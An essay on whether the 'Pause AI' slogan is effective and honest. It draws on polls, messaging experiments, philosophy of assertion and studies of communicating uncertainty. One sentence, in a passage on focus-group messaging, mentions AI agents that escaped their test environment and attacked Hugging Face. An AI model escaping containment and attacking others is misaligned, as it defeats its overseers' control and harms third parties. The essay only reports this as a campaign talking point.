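Ipsos (2020) surveyed 686 adults for ABC News on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It asked the same people about the movement to "defund the police" and then about cutting their local police budget to pay for other services. HuffPost reports that it and YouGov polled 1,000 adults on 8–10 June. AlterNet's *Defunding the police is popular, but you'd never know it* (2020) gives the wording of a Yahoo News poll. This appears to be the poll for which YouGov (2020) interviewed 1,570 adults on 9 and 10 June. The table adds figures from Morning Consult's *Movement to ‘Defund The Police’ Isn’t Popular*,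 a Gallup survey reported by 10TV, and Ipsos' *Americans agree with police reform*.

| Pollster | What it asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for ABC | The movement to "defund the police" | 34% | 64% |
| HuffPost/YouGov | "Defunding the police" | 27% | |
| Morning Consult | The "defund the police" movement | | 58% |
| Ipsos for ABC | Cutting the local police budget, "even if that means fewer police officers", to fund mental health, housing and education | 39% | 60% |
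| Morning Consult | Redirecting local police funds to community development | 43% | 42% |
| Gallup | Cutting police budgets and moving the money to social programs | 47% | |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | Gradually redirecting funds to social workers, drug counsellors and mental health experts who respond to non-violent emergencies | 49% | 30% |
| Ipsos | Moving some police money into officer training and local programs | 76% | |

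Support for the described policy ranges from 39% to 76%, depending on how the pollster described it, so such figures don't clearly show, as people often claim, that a bad slogan hid a popular policy. When Ipsos mentioned that the policy could mean fewer officers, it was only 5 points more popular than the slogan. The version with 76% support would spend some of the money on training police officers, which isn't really defunding them.

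Most people also understood the slogan fairly well. When HuffPost and YouGov asked what it meant, 56% chose significantly cutting the size of police forces and the scope of their work, and only 19% chose abolishing them. About a quarter weren't sure. Respondents picked from a list, so some may have recognised a meaning they wouldn't have thought of themselves. But widespread confusion with abolition can't explain why so few people supported the slogan.

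In an experiment described in Good Authority, the researchers Kyle Peyton, Paige Vaughn and Gregory Huber randomly divided about 1,000 adults into three groups on 15 June. They asked one group about "protests against police brutality", another about "protests by Black Lives Matter" and the third about "protests to defund the police". Support was about 20 points lower for "defund the police" than for "police brutality". With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points. In a second survey in July, they asked everyone all three questions in random order and got a similar result. Democrats, Republicans and independents were all less supportive when the protests were described as being "to defund the police", though majorities of Black respondents supported the protests under every description.

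This is a problem for Elmore. If people mostly ignored the demand and heard a more general message, such as that police violence is serious and can be stopped by people like them, the wording should have made little difference. Instead, many people seem to have judged the protesters by what they demanded. The comparison isn't quite fair to the slogan, since almost anyone can oppose brutality without giving anything up. Later work by the same researchers suggests that the policy was a large part of the trouble. In *Mass support for proposals to reshape policing*, Vaughn, Peyton and Huber found opposition to defunding "both in terms of slogan and substance", apparently because people didn't want the police to be less involved.

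People also drew inferences about politicians. Joe Biden, then the presumptive Democratic nominee for president, had said he opposed defunding the police. Yet 28% of registered voters in the HuffPost poll thought he supported it, and nearly a third weren't sure. Donald Trump's campaign was running an ad accusing Biden of failing to stand up to people who wanted to "defund or even abolish" the police. Advocates choosing a slogan have to consider how opponents will use it, as well as what it means to someone who reads it on a sign.

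### What polls on AI can tell an advocate

"Pause AI" starts with much more public support than "defund the police" had. After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on how it framed the question. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the survey and found 51% support. By comparison, 27% to 34% supported defunding the police.

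In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought it should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines supporters of a permanent ban with supporters of a conditional one, so an advocate can't cite it as support for either alone.

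A British poll shows how much the wording matters. YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. A law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release had 87% support, while a ban on developing AI smarter than humans had 60%. Elmore's main aim was to make developers prove safety, so by this measure her reason for a pause is more popular than a ban. A slogan based on that reason might persuade more people, but "prove it's safe" gives legislators more room to accept a weak proof.

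Both organisations that paid for these polls want AI companies to stop or slow down, and they chose the questions. Gallup has less of a stake. Working with a think tank that wants the US to stay ahead in AI, it surveyed about 3,100 Americans in spring 2025 and found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development became slower. The large majorities that 80,000 Hours cites also want careful development even if this reduces America's lead over China. These results are more informative than answers to a question that mentions no trade-off. As with the police budgets, though, the answers depend heavily on which drawback the pollster names, and "slower development" sounds like a smaller sacrifice than "fewer new medicines".

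But few people yet give the issue high priority, and 80,000 Hours considers their opinions flexible and fast-changing. Someone who has never thought about a pause can tell a pollster they support one, but they might then vote based on food prices or change their mind when they hear an opponent. The polls are therefore evidence that many people are open to the demand, but not that they would act on it. They also don't measure the effect of a slogan, because poll questions explain the policy, while people who pass a protest have to work it out for themselves.

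### Experiments with AI risk messages

Researchers learn more about a message's effect when they show it to some people and not to others. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. That rules out one unintended inference, that present problems don't matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction draws money and regulators' attention away from those problems.

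Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, compared fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about AI risk with no appeal. The fearful appeal raised people's estimates of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful appeal raised support for regulation most, partly because it made people think regulation would work. This fits Elmore's view that people need to believe in a remedy as well as a danger. But participants got a full appeal that argued for hope, and it isn't obvious that the word "pause" on a sign makes anyone feel hopeful in the same way.

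Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health make people worry more about AI than messages about extinction do. If so, much of the appeal of "Pause AI" may come from fears that have little to do with the advocate's own. A law on chatbots for children could then satisfy the public without doing anything about superintelligence.

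Campaign consultants have tried combining these worries. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages in July and August. The story that worked best began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. It appealed to both sexes and both ideologies, but it argued for "safety guardrails", a milder demand than a pause. Focus groups are small, and because nobody in them hears the other side, they can't test Miles's warning that if an advocate makes three arguments, opponents can rebut just the weakest one and appear to win. Elmore wasn't sure that this warning applied to advocacy.

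Long messages can change minds a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and its median estimate was already high. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Passers-by see a protest sign for only a few seconds and haven't chosen to hear about AI risk, so a slogan may affect them differently.

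People can also draw unintended conclusions from a warning that makes no demand. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many who rejected it objected to the comparison, with replies such as "It's not nuclear war bad". They might still have supported action on AI, so the statement's wording could have misled anyone who concluded from their answers that they opposed regulation.

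### How to test "Pause AI"

Nobody appears to have published a study of what people take from "Pause AI" itself. Several kinds of message have made people more worried about AI, which is encouraging for Elmore. There is much less evidence that a short demand makes people believe in a remedy, and the "defund" experiment suggests they may pay more attention to the demand than she expects.

A survey experiment could test her claim. Researchers would randomly divide participants into four groups and show three of the groups a photograph of the same protest for a few seconds, changing only the sign. The first group's sign would read "Pause AI", the second's would be a warning with no demand, such as "AI is dangerous", and the third's would be a qualified demand, such as "Pause frontier AI, with China". The fourth group would see no protest. A sign expressing doubt would need its own group, because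 it might also change how much people trust the protesters. After some unrelated questions, all the participants would answer the same questions about AI, and those who saw a sign would also say what they remembered.

| Elmore's prediction | Question to ask | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People remember the demand | "What did the protesters want?", answered in the participant's own words | Most "Pause AI" answers mention stopping or slowing AI |
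| They think AI more dangerous | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe? | Higher with "Pause AI" than with no protest |
| They believe in a remedy | Could governments prevent this, and could people like you help? | Higher with "Pause AI" than with the warning |
| They support useful policies | Do you support a treaty, a national pause, safety tests? | Support rises most for policies the advocate wants |
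| They draw few regrettable conclusions | Would the protesters ban the AI you use now? | No more say yes than with the qualified demand |

The comparison with the warning matters most for Miles. If the demand adds nothing to what people learn from a warning, he can keep "Careful Now", or use a more frightening warning, and avoid endorsing a policy he doubts. Belief in the danger may barely move in any group, because so many Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Unlike in 2023, audiences may now have more to learn about what anyone could do about the danger than about the danger itself, and a demand should teach them more about that than a warning does.

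The answers about policies would also bear on Leicht's fear of a botched pause. If "Pause AI" raised support for a national pause by 4 points but support for a verified treaty by only 1 (invented figures), advocates who want a treaty would have a reason to put "treaty" on the sign. Politicians who want a quick victory would notice the difference in support for the two policies, although public support isn't the same as the chance that a law will pass.

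Such an experiment needs a lot of people, because a glance at a sign probably has a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two groups when about half of people say yes, researchers need roughly 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 in all. For a 2-point difference, they need about 9,800 in each group. A study of a few hundred people that found no effect would therefore be very weak evidence about whether Elmore was right.

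Researchers should also test the signs against opposing messages. They could show half of each group an advertisement that describes the protesters as people who want to ban AI and let China win, then see which sign holds up best. To test Arnold's idea, they could ask participants to describe the protest to someone else, who describes it to another person, and so on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used this method in *Remembering* (1932) and found that stories became shorter and more conventional with each retelling. If "with China" disappeared after one or two retellings, the qualified demand would offer little protection against a one-sided pause. A second survey weeks later would show whether any effects lasted.

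Advocates who can't afford this can at least ask 50 passers-by at a protest what the people with the signs want. They would find out about common misreadings, though not whether the signs had changed anybody's mind. If one passer-by in ten thinks the protesters want to shut down every AI system, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of the 50 will say so.

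## Judging whether a simple demand is honest

Miles said it felt "almost dishonest" to demand a policy that he thought had a 20% chance of making things worse. Yet if he had carried a "Pause AI" sign, he wouldn't have said anything false, because a demand can't be true or false. Any dishonesty would have to come from what the sign led people to believe about him. Passers-by would probably assume that he wanted a pause and had some confidence in it.

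One test is whether the people who hear a protester demand a pause would feel misled if they learned how likely the protester thinks it is that a pause would help. To apply this test fairly, an advocate has to know what people normally infer about someone who makes a demand.

### Demands and assertions

"A pause will make us safer" is an assertion, and it is false if a pause makes us less safe. "Pause AI" is a directive, the philosopher John Searle's term in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) for an attempt to get somebody to do something, such as an order, request or plea. On his account, an assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it, while a directive is sincere if the speaker wants the hearer to carry it out.

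A speaker can add a doubt to a demand more naturally than to an assertion. "A pause will make us safer, but I don't know that it will" sounds absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* credits G. E. Moore with noticing such sentences, which may well be true but sound wrong when asserted. "Pause AI, though I don't know that it will help" only sounds hesitant, like telling a friend to take an umbrella although it might not rain. A demand does sound absurd if the speaker denies wanting it met, as in "Pause AI, but I don't want you to".

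To demand a pause honestly, a protester like Miles has to want one and also think it would be good for the public. Searle's standard for directives requires only that he want it. That is too lenient here, because most people who see the sign can't pause anything and take it partly as advice about what to support. In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle distinguished advice from requests and held that people who give advice sincerely must believe it would benefit the hearer. A car dealer who advises a customer to buy a car he thinks is wrong for her deceives her, even if he sincerely wants her to buy it.

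### How sure an advocate has to be

Philosophers disagree about how sure people must be before they assert something. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know, a rule called the knowledge norm. He compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without authority. In support, he points out that people may challenge almost any assertion with "Do you know that?", even if the speaker said nothing about knowing. Many people also think it wrong to state flatly, before the draw, that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even if it is one of a million tickets and has a 99.9999% chance of losing.

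By that standard, even an advocate who is 95% sure that a pause will make us safer shouldn't assert it. Opponents would also have to stop confidently predicting that a pause will make us less safe.

Other philosophers find the knowledge norm too strict, and some require only that the claim be reasonable to believe. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) go further in *Assertion is Weak*. In their example, Liam is guessing which takeaway food John will bring home. He gives Indian food a 55% chance, Chinese 25%, Thai 15% and Italian 5%, and it seems fine for him to say he thinks John will bring Indian. They argue that plain assertion requires no more than this kind of belief, because speakers trade accuracy against being informative. Liam could avoid error by saying only that John would bring food, but that wouldn't help anyone.

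An advocate who is 80% sure a pause will help could then say outright that it will. But people deciding whether to support a pause would want to hear about a 20% chance of harm, whereas nobody suffers much if Liam is wrong about dinner. It is better to let the standard vary with the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* lists several philosophers who think some contexts require knowledge and others require less. In Sanford Goldberg's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the standard depends partly on what people in a conversation can reasonably assume they all believe about their interests and what they need to know. Two friends chatting about a pause can therefore speak more loosely than an expert briefing a legislator.

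Claims about what to do may also need less certainty than claims about what will happen. Ishani Maitra and Brian Weatherson argue that if people should do something, they are in a position to say that they should do it. A hiker who thinks a storm is 80% likely, and that this is a good enough reason to turn back, can say "We should turn back" without knowing that a storm is coming. An advocate can similarly say "We should pause AI" without being sure enough to say "A pause will make us safer". Maitra and Weatherson were writing about what speakers themselves should do, so their argument doesn't directly cover what a government should do. But voters have to decide which policies to support, and an advocate is partly telling them how to decide.

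By the break-even rule, an advocate who accepts Miles's 20% chance of harm but thinks the harm would be ten times as large as the benefit shouldn't demand a pause, even though it would probably help. An advocate who thinks a pause has a 45% chance of helping, a 45% chance of making no real difference and a 10% chance of doing harm could honestly demand one, as long as they think the harm would be at most 4.5 times as large as the benefit.

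Someone who demands a policy therefore implies that they have considered the risks and would rather have the policy than not, however likely they think it is to work. Miles met this condition by the middle of the dialogue, when he said he was convinced that pausing was better than not pausing.

### Misleading people without lying

Listeners may still think he is surer than he is. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), distinguishes lying from misleading. To lie, a person has to say something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth, so jokes and metaphors don't count. A person can mislead while saying only true things. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who is severely allergic to peanuts, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully answers that he didn't.

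Saul concludes that misleading people is not generally less wrong than lying to them, except in special settings such as courtrooms. An advocate who secretly opposes a pause therefore can't excuse a "Pause AI" sign by saying that it contains no false statement.

One commenter on the dialogue defended simple signs by appealing to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of language games. Wittgenstein thought that people use words in many different activities, such as telling jokes, giving orders and making promises, and that each activity has its own conventions. The commenter argued that protests have conventions too, and that people generally understand that a sign leaves out qualifications. But the commenter also saw a risk in taking this defence too far and wanted advocates to be more open about their reasoning.

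The defence works well for details such as how long a pause should last or how inspectors would enforce it, since nobody expects those on a sign. It also excuses some doubt, because few people imagine that everyone in a crowd is certain. It is weaker for a protester who thinks the policy has a one in five chance of backfiring, because passers-by probably assume that protesters think their demand is safer than that.

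The convention doesn't excuse leaving out doubts when listeners don't know it or have no reason to apply it. If Miles said "pause AI" in one of his videos, his viewers would expect him to mention any serious doubts, since explaining AI safety is his job and a video has room for them. If a newspaper printed a scientist's photograph with the slogan underneath, readers might take the slogan for an expert's considered advice. Under Goldberg's standard, a convention excuses leaving something out only if the speaker and the listeners can each assume that the other knows about it.

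Tamay, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised "Pause AI" slogans and profile emojis as inadequate for such a complex topic. A reply pointed out that advocacy always loses information because the public has less time for a subject than experts do. That is true, but some losses matter more than others. People can know what an advocate wants without knowing the details of a treaty, but not without knowing that the advocate thinks the treaty would probably do harm.

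### Being effective and being honest

Climate scientists faced a similar problem decades earlier. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider described what he called a "double ethical bind". He and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth as scientists, including every doubt, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and media coverage. So they had to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and make little mention of their doubts. He thought each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* (Curry, 2011) quotes the passage in full.

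Critics have often quoted the passage without that last sentence, which makes it sound like a licence to exaggerate. But the sentence only expresses a hope and doesn't explain how to fulfil it. Schneider's later advice was more useful. In a summary by Chris Russill that Curry reproduces, he told scientists to use familiar metaphors, offer fuller accounts to people who wanted them, and state how certain they were and how much of that certainty was personal judgement. Shortly before his death in 2010, he gave a sceptical television audience a short, alarming statement that still included the probability: "I don't take 10% risks with planetary life support system". He made clear that this reflected his own values.

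Schneider's problem was easier than Miles's in one respect, because it concerned doubt about the danger rather than about the remedy. A 10% chance of catastrophe can be a good reason to act, so admitting that the catastrophe is unlikely needn't weaken the demand. Doubt about the remedy directly weakens the demand, so an advocate has more to gain by hiding it.

Some philosophers have defended hiding doubts. In 2018 Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denied that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out his arguments before rejecting them:

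- **Sincerity.** A scientist may speak for a panel whose conclusion she personally doubts. Listeners need to know that the panel reached its conclusion properly, and her private opinion is beside the point.
- **Openness.** Many people have a false picture of how science works. If they see scientists being stubborn or arguing over data, they may reject sound results.
- **Honesty about uncertainty.** Policymakers may take an admission of doubt as a reason to do nothing. A falsely precise estimate might get them to believe something true and act on it.

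John illustrates the last argument with a shepherd who shouts that a pack of wolves is attacking the sheep, because the villagers wouldn't come for one wolf. The shepherd's claim is false, but it leads the villagers to believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, discusses John's term for this, to "well-lead" people, the benevolent counterpart of misleading them. Moore thinks experts do it often. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who hears his colleagues disagree about trade agreements in seminars but finds that they leave out their caveats in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

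The shepherd's case gives little support to an uncertain advocate. The shepherd knows that the sheep are in danger and that villagers with sticks will help. Miles is more like a shepherd who thinks there is a 20% chance that the villagers will stampede the flock over a cliff. To well-lead people, a speaker has to know where they ought to end up, and there is no scientific consensus that a pause would help. John also proposes a duty to avoid "wishful speaking", which Figdor explains as presenting poorly established claims to achieve some practical end. An advocate who announces that a pause will make us safe, in order to get a law passed, would violate that duty. So although John rejects a general duty of honesty, his view gives advocates little justification for hiding doubts about a pause.

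The argument about sincerity is more useful to them. A press officer for PauseAI could honestly explain the group's position despite her own doubts, because reporters know she is speaking for the group. But this reasoning wouldn't apply to an advocate who endorses the policy in their own name.

Moore's main objection is that well-leading works only if listeners don't know about it. It also requires them to trust the speaker already, and it can destroy that trust if they find out. In 2009 private emails between climate scientists became public, and some seemed to show the scientists withholding data and rival papers from others. Moore says closer inspection revealed nothing like fraud, but that the scientists' efforts to avoid scrutiny made the scandal worse. *Lying increases trust in science* reports that openness about bad news lowers trust, but recommends correcting the public's idealised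 view of science rather than deceiving people.

Figdor objects that well-leading is as disrespectful as the wishful speaking that John condemns, since in both cases the speaker manipulates people's beliefs for their own good or someone else's. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also calls John's position a form of paternalism and rejects it. Moore recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of American doctors would not tell patients that they had cancer. Many of those doctors presumably meant well, but few patients today would accept not being told.

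Moore adds that people rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on politicians, journalists or movements they trust to look into a matter for them, as many people relied on the activist group ACT UP during the AIDS epidemic. Miles does this for viewers who don't have time to study AI policy. If he hid his doubts, he would be deceiving people who came to him because they couldn't check for themselves.

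### Keeping quiet about wanting a stop

An advocate can also mislead people by demanding too little. In an October 2023 essay, Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, accused many people they had met in AI safety of doing this. These people thought it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI but considered that infeasible. They promoted milder policies and kept quiet about wanting a stop because they feared they would lose influence by seeming extreme. Leahy and Gabe call this lying for personal gain. In their view, people lie when they hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever their intentions.

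They also argue that such silence does damage. They had often been told that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about stopping. By staying silent, people who privately agreed had made those who said so publicly look like extremists, which made it harder for the next person to speak.

The most popular comment on the essay replied that hiding a belief like this may be misleading, and perhaps dishonest, but isn't what people usually mean by lying. Saul would agree that it isn't lying, but if misleading is generally as wrong as lying, Leahy and Gabe's criticism is nearly as strong without the word. The commenter's stronger objection was that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 as the most they expect to get, as long as they don't hide their preference when it comes up. Another commenter doubted that most of the people Leahy and Gabe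 had in mind wanted a stop, and worried that their standard would treat genuine disagreement as "secret dishonesty".

A third commenter described a case where the charge seems more deserved. In May 2023 Sam Altman testified under oath to a US Senate committee. He had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal brought this up but then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not stated his worst fear. When asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". This was vague rather than false, but if he had extinction in mind, senators deciding how to regulate his company would have good reason to feel misled.

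In October 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a long answer to people who had asked him to say publicly whether he favoured a pause. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause now, with governments restricting both training and the production of the most useful chips. But he was unsure about the partial pauses that a campaign might produce. He thought a US law capping training runs at the level of the day's best models would probably be good, even before other countries joined. A pause by executive order would be bad, he thought, if enforcement was patchy and the next president would probably cancel it. He described both judgements as guesses, and said he had no settled view on whether he should campaign for any particular policy.

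Karnofsky also worried that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition, so he explained what he would support if others did. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. At the time he was promoting responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to adding safeguards or pausing if their models become dangerous enough. Leahy and Gabe thought the industry was using these policies to make continued scaling look safe. Karnofsky said the policies weren't enough without regulation, which should almost certainly be stricter.

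A reader might think he is mistaken or too close to the industry, but could hardly feel misled about his credences. The statement is far too long for a sign, and a voter couldn't tell from it whether to support the next bill. But it works as a public record, and someone who carries a sign could also publish a statement like it.

His statement distinguishes doubting that a pause will happen from doubting that it would help. These two reasons for not endorsing a pause are easy to confuse. Leahy and Gabe's charge applies only to people who give the first reason in private and let the public assume the second. Advocates can find out which reason they have by imagining that tomorrow the legislature passes the exact pause they have in mind. If they would be pleased, they doubt only that it will happen, and should say so when a pause comes up. If they would be worried, they doubt that it would help,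 and declining to endorse it accurately reflects their view.

Many people will welcome the ideal pause but worry about the one they think a legislature would pass. They can honestly endorse the first and oppose the second, which was roughly Karnofsky's position on the worst of the partial pauses. They shouldn't give in to pressure to endorse "a pause" just because an ideal version would work. But if they never mention the ideal version, officials may not learn that many experts want it, which would make it even less likely to happen.

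### What campaigning does to a campaigner's beliefs

Miles also worried about deceiving himself. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, where workers must keep out dust, and political argument to mud wrestling. He doubted that anyone could do both at once. A campaigner might choose a wording because it persuades people, forget the reason, and come to believe the distorted version. Campaigners also have an incentive to sound more confident than they are, and then to become that confident. If they make the cause part of their identity, noticing a mistake hurts more. Miles noticed some of this in himself, although in his videos he was only trying to explain things.

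The three options he saw were to stick to the truth, do what works in politics, or switch between the two. The first two each give up something important. He thought switching wasn't really viable, because people can't be trusted to keep the two sets of beliefs apart, and trying to do so already departs from the truth.

Elmore replied that people can switch. She thought the fear of contamination was excessive because it implied that someone who lapsed once could never sincerely seek the truth again. It reminded her of her own scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. When a commenter later insisted that nobody recovers from deliberately deceiving themselves, she answered that people do, and that many are truthful in some areas while fooling themselves in others. She also rejected the idea that she had slid into activism because it was easy or fun, saying that other AI safety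 people had disapproved, open-source developers had been nasty to her, and she hadn't enjoyed it.

Her unhappiness shows that she didn't take up protest for pleasure, but people can also talk themselves into things that make them miserable. *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, provides better evidence on Miles's worry. It studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team a side. Debaters became more confident in the side they had to defend and shifted their beliefs about relevant facts in its favour. Hearing an hour of arguments from both sides didn't remove the effect, and neither did paying them ten times as much for accurate answers.

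These were experienced debaters who regularly argue for positions they don't hold, so they should have been among the people best able to do so without changing their beliefs. Miles is therefore right that arguing for a position changes what people believe. But the effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, which suggests that Elmore is right that it needn't dominate their beliefs. Campaigners can also change their minds. The person who replied to Tamay, who had founded a criminal justice group, thought that advocates of US monetary policy had adjusted their recommendations well as the economy changed, while criminal justice reformers mostly hadn't.

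Self-deception is a problem for the test of honesty, because advocates who have talked themselves from 80% confidence to 95% can report the higher figure sincerely. Miles could guard against this by writing down his credence and reasons before joining a campaign, then later asking someone outside it whether anything he had learned since justified a change.

### Four people and one sign

Suppose four people have thought about a pause, and each expects that it would either help or do an equal amount of harm. The numbers are invented.

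The first advocate is 95% sure that a pause would help, and carries a "Pause AI" sign. Few people would feel misled if they learned about her 5% doubt, since people are rarely more certain than that about any policy. She should still be careful about saying "A pause will save us", because she doesn't know that it will.

The second is 80% sure and carries the same sign, as Miles might have done. His sign is still honest. He could truthfully say yes if someone asked whether he wanted a pause. Some passers-by would be surprised to learn about his doubts, but they don't have to decide anything on the spot, and no law will pass without a long public argument about its risks. A patient would be furious to discover that her surgeon had kept quiet about a 20% chance that an operation would make her worse, because he had time to tell her and she had to decide based on what he said. The sign-holder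 would become dishonest if he claimed to be sure, or hid his doubts from a legislator or from viewers who had come to him for an explanation.

The third is only 45% sure that a pause would help, so he thinks it would do harm on balance. He carries the sign because he is convinced that the campaign will frighten politicians into moderate regulation. People who learned this would be right to feel misled, because they thought he wanted a pause and he would be dismayed to get one. He can't defend himself by saying that campaigners always ask for more than they expect, because a trade union that demands a 10% raise and expects 5% would gladly accept the 10%. He also couldn't explain his strategy in public without ruining it, which is Moore's objection to well-leading. He could honestly join the same march with a sign that said "Regulate AI".

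The fourth is as sure as the first but says nothing. If she is a nurse who has never discussed AI in public, her silence misleads nobody, whatever else might be wrong with it. If she is a well-known safety researcher who promotes testing rules and changes the subject when reporters ask about a pause, they will probably conclude that she opposes a pause, and they would feel misled to learn that she was 95% sure it would help. Elmore suspected that many people kept quiet because they feared for their job prospects. Miles called this "straightforward cowardice", though he granted that there was a case for keeping access to the companies. The researcher may have good reasons not to campaign for a pause, but she can avoid deceiving anyone by telling reporters that she would support one and is working on testing rules because she doesn't expect a pause to happen.

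## Stating doubt without losing trust

An advocate who is open about her doubts may fear that people will stop listening to her, or that endorsing a policy at all will make them trust her less. Researchers have tested both fears, though mostly with scientists and official statistics rather than campaigners.

### What admitting doubt costs

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a numerical range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the estimate was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number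 was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Average trust in the people who wrote the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

The next three experiments varied the amount of uncertainty (877 people), the wording (1,200 people) and the topic (1,050 people). The new topic was migration, which is more controversial. The table combines the results of all four experiments. Each figure is the difference from the answers of people who read the estimate alone, divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

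| Effect on | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | No clear effect | −0.21 |

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website answered questions about it. Some had read that unemployment rose to 3.9%, and others that it rose to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much.

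The vague sentence lowered trust more than the range did, partly because it conveyed more doubt. But it also lowered trust more relative to the doubt it conveyed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see a range as a sign of incompetence because it looks precise.

Later studies mostly agree that admitting doubt doesn't damage trust in the speaker. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found, in an experiment with 10,519 people, that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies individually found no effect. Most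 of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator, so they are weaker evidence about a speaker the audience already knows.

People can keep trusting a speaker and still become less keen on what she wants. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that error ranges and probabilities didn't significantly affect credibility but made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.15 on the same scale as the table. An advocate who mentions a 20% chance that a pause will backfire should therefore expect to lose a little support. That response is reasonable, because the risk is a good reason to be less enthusiastic.

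*Paper Summary*, by the AI risk research group AI Impacts, concludes from the van der Bles experiments that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is reasonable for statistics, but a statistician who gives a range for unemployment isn't asking anyone to do anything. Miles's doubt is about the future, and it is a reason to refuse the demand. Van der Bles and colleagues warn that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with than uncertainty about present facts.

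### Which kind of doubt it is

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, looked at 48 publications describing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They divided uncertainty into four kinds, which an advocate might express about a pause as follows:

- **Technical**, an error range or a probability: "There is about a 20% chance that a pause would backfire."
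- **Deficient**, a known gap in knowledge: "Nobody has ever paused frontier AI."
- **Scientific**, the possibility that any conclusion may later change: "This is our best judgement today, and new evidence could alter it."
- **Consensus**, disagreement among experts or in the evidence: "Some experts think a pause would make things worse."

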